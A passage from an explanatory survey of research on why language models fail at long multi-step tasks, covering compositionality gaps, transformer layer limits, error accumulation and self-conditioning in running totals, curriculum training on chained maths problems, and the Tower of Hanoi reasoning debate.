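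Still, solving a problem with hundreds of blocks doesn't require finding a difficult order, because the test accepts any valid plan. In their written reasoning, the Gemini models often used the easy recipe of moving everything to the table and rebuilding. Their success mostly shows that they can carry out a very long plan accurately, which is impressive. On a problem about controlling a lift, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Under the multiplication rule, a model needs about 99.96% accuracy per step to have an even chance of completing a plan that long.

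The comparison with conventional planners also needs care, because LAMA and Scorpion Maidu are general-purpose programs with no built-in procedure for stacking blocks. Gupta and Nau's procedure would solve all 45 problems on an ordinary computer.

Random names were meant to test whether the models could plan without relying on familiar words. They are only a partial test here, because Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised the blocks world from its structure alone and may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But it never recognised four other kinds of problem, and it solved 134 of those with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary ones, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain how well it did on them with random names.

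The models did less well on some problems without such a recipe. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, the player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini fell even further behind in planning routes and tasks for planetary rovers, solving 16 problems to LAMA's 34, so irreversible mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

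*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) takes up the harder problem of finding the shortest plans, which Corrêa and colleagues did not ask for and where they say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage. It compares the reasoning behind blocks problems to finding a route through a star-shaped network, where several paths lead out from the centre and only one reaches the target. The paths don't branch, so the first step determines the rest of the route. A planner that can follow any path perfectly still has to work out which one to take.

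## Two-part questions: both answers known, the combined answer wrong

Stacking blocks can be hard because it can be done in so many orders. A question that combines two facts can usually be worked out in only one sensible order, but language models that answer both parts correctly can still get the combined question wrong.

To answer "When did the person who gave the 'I have a dream' speech die?", a model needs to know that Martin Luther King Jr. gave the speech and that he died on 4 April 1968. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked models in the GPT-3 family questions like this, and also asked for each fact separately. Among the questions where a model got both facts right, they measured the share where it got the combined question wrong, which they called the compositionality gap. Larger models knew more of the single facts, but the gap did not shrink.

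A share calculated this way can exaggerate the problem. Suppose a model gets any single fact right 90% of the time, its errors are random, and combining facts adds no difficulty. It will get both facts right separately 81% of the time and the combined question right 81% of the time, so the composition gap is zero if measured as the difference between the two rates. But even after getting both facts right separately, the model has to produce them again for the combined question and will make an error 19% of the time, so Press's measure gives a gap of 19%.

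Longer calculations seemed to show the same weakness. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also found that accuracy on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list fell to near zero as the problems grew. They concluded that models match patterns from their training instead of working through the steps. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2023, but as a general rule it is hard to reconcile with the 1,729-step lift plan that GPT-5 produced two years later.

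### Answering in one go

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested newer models for this gap on 18 kinds of two-part task, such as finding the birth year of a book's author, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompt showed ten solved examples, and the model had to answer straight away. Depending on the task, a small Llama 3 model failed 20% to 100% of the combined questions whose parts it could do.

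On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, and from 74% to 49% in the OLMo 2 family. Unlike in GPT-3, increasing the model's size narrowed the gap, but by less and less. The Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did no better than the one with 70 billion.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same company. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Khandelwal and Pavlick could not tell exactly why o4-mini did so much better, since its design is secret. Its 18% gap is small enough that ordinary slips might explain much of it.

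They also looked for the middle answer inside some of the models by converting the internal state after each layer into words. When a model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite showed up before the Spanish answer. When it had to give the year of birth of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even when the year was right. It seems to have gone straight from the film to the year. The model may answer what looks like a two-part question with a single association, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it combined anything.

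### Why one pass limits the chain

These models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. To answer immediately, a model must find King's name in earlier layers and his date of death in later ones. It can fail if it stores the date only in layers before the point where it finds the name.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced this failure in a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it on invented facts, each stated on its own, and on two-fact questions built from some of them. The model learned to answer new two-fact questions, but only if the second fact had also come second in some of the training questions. If a fact had appeared only on its own, the model never learned to use it as a second step, however long it was trained.

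The researchers traced the problem to how the layers divided the work. The model had found the middle answer by the fifth layer, which left the second lookup to the upper layers. But when the model learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers looked it up and the upper layers only passed the result on, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact themselves. The researchers then changed the design so that the output went through the same layers a second time. The model could then use the same layers to look up both facts, and it succeeded on every kind of two-fact question in the test.

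Training on ordinary text doesn't easily solve the problem either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks for a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Even after training on a trillion tokens, most models with 8 billion parameters did little better than that, and the best reached about 50%. Asking first who was born in the same year would split the question into two easy ones.

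Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a single transformer layer cannot reliably answer some two-part questions. Suppose a text lists each employee's manager and each manager's home city, then asks where Ann's manager lives. The text defines two functions, g from employees to managers and f from managers to cities, and the question asks for f(g(Ann)). A layer gathers information from the whole text at once, so it can find out who Ann's manager is but cannot then look up that person's city. To be sure of answering, it would have to gather the whole list of cities in advance.

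With n managers and n possible cities, that list takes n log₂ n bits to record. The layer collects information through H components called attention heads, each of which passes on about d numbers of p bits. If

H × d × p < n log₂ n,

the list doesn't fit, and the layer must get some of the questions wrong. For instance, 32 heads that each pass on 128 numbers of 16 bits can carry 65,536 bits, which is enough for a list of about 5,300 managers.

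The theorem therefore applies only to a single layer and a very long list, and it assumes that the list has no pattern that would allow a shorter summary. It shows that the layer will make some errors, but not how well it does on a typical question. Peng and colleagues call results like theirs "mere warnings". Real models have dozens of layers, and each gives the model another chance to look something up. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to several layers by using longer chains of functions. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for one layer of a state-space model, a rival design, so the limit isn't unique to transformers.

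Writing out the reasoning avoids this limit. Once the model has written "Ann's manager is Boris", the name is part of the text, and the next pass has to look up only one fact. The length of the chain it can follow then depends on how much it writes, not on how many layers it has. *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that a transformer can in principle carry out any computation that is fast in the sense used for planning problems, provided it writes out enough steps. However, Peng and colleagues showed that when the same kind of lookup has to be repeated many times, the length of the written reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the problem's size.

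### Easy choices and easy sums

When models write out their steps, the gap nearly disappears on the kind of question that Press and colleagues asked, as we would expect if the limit of a single pass were its only cause. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models reason step by step through two-fact questions that Press's group had written. The models got both facts right separately 53% of the time and the combined question right 52% of the time. Most of the remaining failures happened because a model didn't know one of the facts.

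But the same models had a large gap on a new set of questions that each require one choice based on everyday knowledge and one piece of arithmetic. In one, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all the electrical items have to go into a weatherproof cabinet. The question is how many items go in. The drill, the cords and the leaf blower are electrical, so the answer is 5. The researchers tested each part separately. They asked which kinds of item belong in the cabinet, and in another question they named the right kinds and asked for the total.

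| Questions | Who answered | Both parts right separately | Combined question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice and arithmetic | 16 models | 80% | 51% |
| Everyday choice and arithmetic | People | 79% | 83% |
| Two facts | 16 models | 53% | 52% |
| Two sums | 16 models | 98% | 97% |

The 16 models are a selection from 61 that the researchers tested. Across all 61, the median was nearly 75% for both parts and 42% for the combination. The people were 45 paid volunteers without special training. Different people answered the parts and the combined version of each question, which may be why people appear to do slightly better on the combination.

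One of the mistakes was on a question about an app that awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only had to say which events qualified, it correctly ruled out basketball, which has ten players in a match. When it also had to count the medals, it included basketball on the grounds that a session might contain several matches, and awarded four medals too many. Its plan and addition were correct, but it got the easy choice of events wrong when the sum was part of the same question, which looks like interference.

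Alazraki and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Longer questions can distract a model, so they added the unneeded numbers to the everyday choice. This lowered accuracy, but much less than combining the parts did. They also prompted the models to break each question into smaller ones and answer them in order, which only reduced the average gap from 29 points to 27.

Their explanation is that questions mixing everyday knowledge with arithmetic are rare in the training data, so models fall back on the processing they use for arithmetic. As evidence, they measured how predictable each question's text was to a model and found the combined questions less predictable than their parts. They also identified the network units that mattered most for each answer in two small models. In one model, the units for the combined question overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic but by only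 3% with those for the everyday choice.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method measures how units contribute to the correct answer, and the combined question and the arithmetic question have the same correct answer. In the garage example, that answer is 5, while the answer to the everyday choice is a list of tools. So the overlap could be high even if the model used its everyday knowledge well. The unfamiliarity of the questions is still a plausible cause, and if it is the cause, more training on mixed questions should close the gap.

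None of the 61 models is among the strongest of late 2026. The researchers also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning models short. The results show that a large gap can remain when models write out their reasoning, but they don't measure how large it is in current models.

### Handing over the plan and the answers

A model that fails a combined question may have lacked a plan, got one of the parts wrong or failed to combine the results. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with a method called OracleLadder. They used GPT-5.4 to break competition-style maths problems into milestones, which are smaller questions on the way to the answer. On average, each problem had about two milestones they could test.

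They set each milestone on its own, and then set the full problem with three levels of help:

1. The problem alone.
2. The problem with a roadmap, which is the list of milestones.
3. The problem with the roadmap and the correct answer to every milestone.

A model had eight attempts at each milestone and eight at the full problem with each level of help. A computer program checked the answers, and one correct answer in eight counted as solving the question. The researchers counted a problem as a composition gap if a model solved every milestone on its own but failed the full problem at every level of help. This is stricter than Press's measure, because a model given the answers to the parts doesn't have to find them again.

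The table gives results for 354 problems. The two further-trained models started from Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers rewarded one for correct final answers and the other for both correct final answers and correct milestones.

| Model | Solved without help | Solved with or without help | Composition gap | Gap after removing grading errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21% | 43% | 48% | 37% |
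| Qwen, rewarded for final answers | 30% | 48% | 44% | 32% |
| Qwen, also rewarded for milestones | 27% | 47% | 47% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 60% | 33% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 36% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40% | 52% | 35% | 25% |

The roadmaps helped. The Qwen model that was also rewarded for milestones solved 96 problems without help, 123 with the roadmap and 140 with the roadmap and answers. A roadmap for a different problem lowered the number to 78, and general advice to break the problem down made no difference. Many failures were therefore due to poor planning. For every model, however, the help made fewer problems solvable than it left unsolved.

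### How much of the gap is real

Those percentages don't describe maths problems in general, because Wang, Ma and colleagues chose problems likely to show the gap. They started with 2,000 problems, and GPT-5.4 wrote valid roadmaps for 1,024 of them. From these they kept the 354 that had at least two testable milestones and where Qwen3-8B-Base failed the whole problem eight times but solved each milestone at least once. This is a sensible way to find cases to study, but it gives little evidence of how common they are.

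Counting a milestone as "solved" after one success in eight attempts also makes it look easier than it is. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of two milestones on any attempt. In eight attempts at each, it has about a 69% chance of solving both at least once. But it has only a 4% chance of getting both right in the same attempt at the full problem, or about a 28% chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts. Most of that gap comes from the model being unreliable on each milestone and needing to get both right together. That unreliability can't explain failures when the model already has the milestone answers, though, because it then only has to combine them.

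The milestone test left out the last step of each roadmap, which combines the earlier results. The researchers neither showed this step to the models nor tested it separately, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model that "solved every step" had therefore solved every step except the last. It may have failed because the last step was itself hard, and not because combining easy steps is hard.

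The roadmaps were often incomplete. Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that the milestone-rewarded Qwen model failed at every level of help. They judged that 50 roadmaps left out a necessary step and that 26 problems had a faulty reference answer. They classed only 18 as genuine failures to combine the steps. If those 100 were typical of the 189 problems that this model never solved, genuine failures would make up about a tenth of the 354.

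Even among those 18, the same model solved 11 at least once in a fresh set of attempts. The researchers also gave all 18, along with every milestone answer, to a different 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and marked the results by hand. It solved 16 at least once, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers.

The last column of the table corrects for only part of this. It leaves out problems where GPT-5.5 flagged a grading error, but keeps those with incomplete roadmaps. GPT-5.5 also flagged only 6 of 20 problems where the researchers had found an error. A gap of 24 to 37% is therefore better read as an upper estimate for this set.

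At least one failure remained after all these checks. The problem asked for an area, and the other Qwen model solved both milestones on its own in all eight attempts. When given both answers, it got the area wrong in all eight attempts, answering 5 or 65/4 instead of 19/4. Given the same answers, gpt-oss-20b got the area right in six of eight attempts.

The result also depends on how finely the roadmap divides the problem. A different model wrote new roadmaps for 39 of the problems, splitting each problem into about seven testable milestones. Under the original roadmaps, 12 of these problems had counted as composition gaps for gpt-oss-20b. Under the finer ones, none did, because gpt-oss-20b failed at least one milestone in each. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since a longer list gives a model more chances to fail and the new milestones had not gone through the same screening. Still,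 some apparent failures to combine easy steps may have been failures on a hard step that the original roadmaps didn't test separately.

Wang, Ma and colleagues also tried their method on ten programming problems, where the milestones were small functions and the final program had to pass a set of tests. The Qwen model passed on 6.5% of attempts without help, 41% with a plan, and 89% with the plan and working versions of the functions. With both, it solved all ten problems at least once, so there was no composition gap. Unlike the maths roadmaps, the plan also described how the functions fitted together. Ten problems are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that much of the difficulty in the maths problems came from the missing last step.

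### Two problems in one context

So far, the parts have been steps towards a single answer. Wolf and colleagues instead gave models two unrelated programming problems in the same context, had them write one program that solved both, and compared the results with those from solving each problem in a fresh context.

They measured difficulty by the average number of attempts needed for one success, which is one divided by the success rate. If a model solves one problem on a quarter of its attempts and the other on a fifth, it needs an average of 20 paired attempts to solve both in separate contexts. That figure already accounts for the chance of failing either problem. If the model needs 100 attempts when both problems share a context, sharing has made the task five times harder.

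A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters needed about twice as many attempts to solve most pairs of short problems in one context as it did to solve them separately, and some pairs took ten times as many. Most pairs of harder competition problems took at least five times as many attempts, and some took 20 times as many. A model with 70 billion parameters did much better on the same competition pairs, but when it was given four problems at once, most sets took more than five to ten times as many attempts as the problems did separately.

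Wolf and colleagues explain this as noise. They assume that text about one problem slightly disturbs the model's internal state while it works on the other, and that the disturbance is as likely to favour the right next token as a wrong one. This still does harm over a long program, because there are far more ways to go wrong than to go right. Under these assumptions, and some limits on how confident the model is and how many correct programs exist, they prove that with high probability

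N(both) ≥ N(first) × N(second) × e^(Δ(L₁ + L₂)/4),

where N is the number of attempts, L₁ and L₂ are the lengths in tokens of the shortest correct solutions, and Δ grows with the strength of the noise. The penalty for sharing a context therefore rises exponentially with the length of the code.

Their measurements support the direction of this effect better than its size. They estimated Δ/4 at about 0.05 by comparing the model's probability of writing a set of reference solutions in each setting. At that rate, solutions totalling 200 tokens would need about 22,000 times as many attempts in one context. The competition solutions were a few hundred tokens long, yet the measured penalty was usually between 5 and 20. The researchers acknowledge that probabilities for programs the model didn't write are less reliable than counts of attempts.

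Separate contexts would avoid the noise, but something then has to combine the results, and Wolf and colleagues note that keeping several agents consistent is itself difficult. GPT-5.5 did better than predicted on chains of 20 online jobs, which suggests that newer models may lose less from a shared context. The same kind of interference could affect desktop agents when researchers join several office tasks into one longer job.

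## Keeping a running total: a known rule applied many times

It is often hard to tell why a model gets a two-part question wrong. The cause of an error is easier to identify in Sinha and colleagues' test of execution, because the model already has the facts and the plan and only has to repeat one easy operation.

### The task

The researchers chose 100 common five-letter English words and assigned each a random whole number from −99 to 99. The model sees the whole table at the start, along with a few solved examples. It then receives one word at a time and has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total that starts at zero, and reply with only the new total.

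Suppose the table lists "alarm" as 88, "coach" as −31 and "doubt" as −64, and the words arrive in that order:

1. For "alarm", the total is 0 + 88 = 88.
2. For "coach", it is 88 − 31 = 57.
3. For "doubt", it is 57 − 64 = −7.

Sinha and colleagues scored single steps and whole runs differently. Suppose the model writes 67 instead of 57 for "coach", and then 3 for "doubt". The second total is wrong, but that step counts as correct because 67 − 64 is 3. The run still fails, because it succeeds only if the model makes no mistakes.

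Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, completed 100 runs each. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 steps, a weakness that a test of the first step alone would mostly have missed. Under the multiplication rule, that means an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per step. At 99%, it would have taken 69 steps for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

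Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, although each model family had at most four sizes to compare. The researchers supplied the facts and the plan, so the improvement cannot be explained by larger models knowing more or planning better, which are the reasons people often assume.

Some of the recorded mistakes were format errors rather than wrong sums. Around 10% of replies broke the format rules. Qwen3-8B broke them more often because it wrote out sums such as "39 + 51 = 90" where the rules allowed only the total.

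The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, even over long runs. When they received each number and only had to add it to their total, their accuracy fell slowly but stayed much higher than on the full task. Looking up a number therefore seems to interfere with keeping the total.

### Planting errors in the history

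Average accuracy per step also fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the text might have caused this, or the model's earlier mistakes might have made later ones more likely. An ordinary run can't separate the two effects, because later steps follow both more text and more mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of text length by replacing the model's earlier replies with their own. They made a chosen share of these replies wrong and measured the model's accuracy at step 100. The amount of text stayed about the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

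Even when every earlier reply was correct, the models were less accurate at step 100 than at the start because the text had grown long. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in those replies. This second effect is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its earlier replies contain errors.

Size helped with only one of these problems. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3, were nearly perfect at step 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another one. The same tendency helps a model pick up a new task from a few examples.

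The reasoning versions of Qwen3 resisted the effect completely. Their accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons:

- These models had further training that rewarded correct answers, which may have weakened their habit of continuing whatever came before.
- The software removes a model's reasoning from earlier steps, so it thinks about each new step afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models never referred back to their earlier answers.

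The experiment doesn't show which reason matters more. But Gemma3 models that wrote out their working when prompted still made more errors after a faulty history, so writing out the working isn't enough by itself.

### What this does to the multiplication rule

Self-conditioning breaks the assumption that errors are independent. The effect of long text breaks a different assumption, that accuracy per step stays constant.

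Only the second of these can lower the chance of a perfect run, because a model's mistakes can't affect its later steps until it has made one. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong until its first mistake and 10% wrong after that. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still about 37%, as the rule predicts. But its average accuracy at step 100 is only about 93%, because most runs contain a mistake by then. Applying the rule to that average would predict far fewer perfect runs than the model achieves.

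Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so soon, since Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed at its first mistake. It matters more in tasks where a run can still succeed after a mistake, because the model becomes less reliable just when it needs to recover.

A wrong total can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number 400 records in a row without reasoning. Over 20 runs, it never miscounted. Serval then repeated the test but raised one number in each run's history by ten. All 20 runs were still exactly ten too high some 16 to 20 steps later, because the model kept correctly adding one to the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps.

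When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model got even this simple count wrong in all 20 runs, although its other work on each record hardly got worse. In a shorter test of 200 records, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text, and in none when a reminder of the correct count followed the text every time. A single reminder after the first error was less dependable, and in 5 of 15 runs it had no visible effect. The reminders came from a program that already had the correct count, and a real system may not have such a program.

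### Hiding the errors or fixing them

If a model's old mistakes cause new ones, hiding them should help. Sinha and colleagues showed a Gemma3 model only its most recent steps, and the model lasted longer when they showed it fewer. Hiding older steps works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total from its history. It would fail in a task that depends on something from much earlier.

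Asking models to check their previous total before each step was less successful. It helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled the context, and accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each step helped only slightly.

The effect of self-conditioning is harder to measure outside such tests. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household chores. These are rough estimates. An agent that keeps repeating a mistake may be copying its earlier output, or it may be unable to find another approach.

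Seeing an earlier error can also be useful if the record shows how the agent fixed it. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error by themselves went on to recover from 57% of their later errors, and from 76% of those of the same type. Practice may explain the difference, but some types of error may just be easier to fix.

It is difficult to decide what to delete from the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites research in which models made more errors on a second attempt when the failed attempt was still in the context, but notes that clearing the context also removes the information about what went wrong.

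### How far reasoning models got

To test how much a model could do in one go, Sinha and colleagues gave it a whole list of words and asked only for the final total. They searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words. Reasoning models did far better. The last column shows the accuracy per word that each result would require under the multiplication rule.

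| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied accuracy per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% |

All four models date from 2025. GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, yet the implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The true accuracies may be lower than the table implies, because a model can correct a slip in its reasoning before it gives the total.

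A model also doesn't have to add up a list one number at a time, because it can add separate groups of numbers and combine the totals. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices (grids of numbers), which they consider harder to compute in parallel. Models that answered immediately couldn't multiply even two matrices. As before, reasoning first helped a great deal.

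### Procedures that end too soon

The multiplication rule assumes that the performer attempts every step, which language models don't always do. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models written procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure started from two numbers, and each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two earlier values. The models could write out their working. On average, their first answer was correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones.

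Many models stopped early, and all 15 were more likely to show too few steps on the longest procedures than on the shortest. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 54 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and it was about 20 for Kimi K2.5, the largest model tested. The low figure for gpt-oss-120b means little, since that model often answered without showing any steps.

Panda and colleagues counted steps by their labels, and this count matched the number of steps carried out in 132 of the 150 outputs they checked. Cases where a model never gave a readable answer made up 29% of the failures on 5-step procedures and 43% on 95-step ones. A model that stops at step 60 of 95 will almost always fail, however accurate its first 60 steps were.

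Among the ten models that usually showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% on 5-step procedures to 28% (about 27 steps) on 95-step procedures. A constant error rate of about 4% per step would produce 89% on the short procedures and about 25% on the long ones. The drop is therefore not evidence that the models became less accurate as they went along.

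The mix of errors also changed with length. Using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step accounted for 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest. Large numbers made some procedures harder, but they can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100.

The study covers only artificial arithmetic and includes no commercial frontier models. It shows that stopping early is a separate way to fail, but not how often the best current systems do it.

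### Training on chained problems

If models lose track in long tasks, training on long tasks might help, but good examples are expensive to collect. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) creates long examples by chaining short school maths problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem.

In one chain, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times as much. She has half the money, and her family gives her another $45, so she is $5 short. James then writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. A program can build such chains and check the final answer.

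Before this training, a small Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.1% and 20.1%. Some of the shortfall may come from awkward numbers that chaining introduced into the later problems. The researchers attribute the shortfall to separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values, that a model doesn't learn from single problems.

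The model was trained with rewards for correct final answers, first on single problems and then on chains of two, three, four and five. The table compares this with the same amount of training on single problems only or on five-problem chains only.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Single problems only | Five-problem chains only | Gradually longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
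| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% |

The order matters because the model earns a reward only when it gets the final answer right. At the start, it solved fewer than 4% of five-problem chains, so training on those alone gave it very little to learn from. Training on shorter chains first helped it solve chains of the next length often enough to learn from them. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of learning, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at full length, but much more slowly if the chains lengthen gradually.

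The benefits carried over to some other tasks. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, and its score on a set of logic problems rose from 22.9% to 47.1%. Its scores on geometry and a grid-based game fell by about one point each.

Even after training, the model did much worse on chains than the multiplication rule would suggest. With 86% accuracy on single problems, the rule predicts 47% success on chains of five, but the model solved under 10%. On chains of eight, training raised its success rate from 0 to only 2.2%.

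### Do small gains bring long tasks within reach?

Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains in accuracy bring large gains in length. Their argument relies on the multiplication rule, under which the same gain in accuracy adds more steps when a model is already accurate. Going from 99% to 99.1% accuracy extends the length from 69 steps to 77, but going from 99.8% to 99.9% extends it from about 346 to 693.

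This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, but it didn't in the paper's own experiment. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step, even when the history contains no mistakes. The length at 50% success is then about 54 steps, compared with 69 at constant accuracy. If the starting error rate falls tenfold to 0.1% but the rise per step stays the same, the length only doubles to about 108 steps, compared with 693 at constant accuracy.

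The argument therefore holds only if models improve on late steps as well as early ones. The planted-error experiment suggests they do. When given a correct history, the largest models were almost as accurate at step 100 as at the start.

The accuracy in the formula has to be the accuracy of a step inside the long task, because measuring steps in isolation can be misleading. In Motwani and colleagues' experiments, training only on single problems raised accuracy on those problems by four points, but success on chains of two rose by only two points and success on chains of four didn't change.

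Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, measured it that way with newer models. Their tasks involve operating real software through typed commands, and most have six segments, each building on the results of the last. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached a segment, it passed 88% of the time on average, compared with 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Over six segments, these rates fell to 47% and 16%.

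## Tower of Hanoi: from early failure to a million correct moves

Solving the Tower of Hanoi, like keeping a running total, means applying a known rule over and over. The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

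Before the largest disk can move, the other N − 1 disks have to get to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to end up on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves for N disks, then

M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1,

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2^N − 1. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023, and twenty need 1,048,575.

Hard blocks problems require searching for the right order, but in the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives every move. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction and going from the last peg back to the first. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

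### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how far reasoning models could get with this puzzle. They asked models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to write out the complete list of moves without using tools. The team collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Any legal solution counted, even if it was longer than necessary. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

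Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to nearly zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of its eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less near the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

The researchers then put a complete algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. Following an algorithm should take much less work than discovering one, so Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble both finding a solution and carrying out logical steps.

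### Which objections hold

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which the Claude Opus model wrote. The paper makes three main objections.

One objection is that some puzzles in the Apple study had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, this is impossible for six or more pairs, but the study counted those cases as failures. The objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible sizes. They point out that their models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

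*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. With a boat that holds four, the model reliably got 100 pairs across, which can take about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work, so the number of pairs is a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is.

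Lawsen also objected that long answers exceed the output limit of 64,000 tokens. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits but a 13-disk one doesn't. The objection was fair for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those with more than 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen accepts this in a corrected version and suggests instead that models stop early to keep their answers short.

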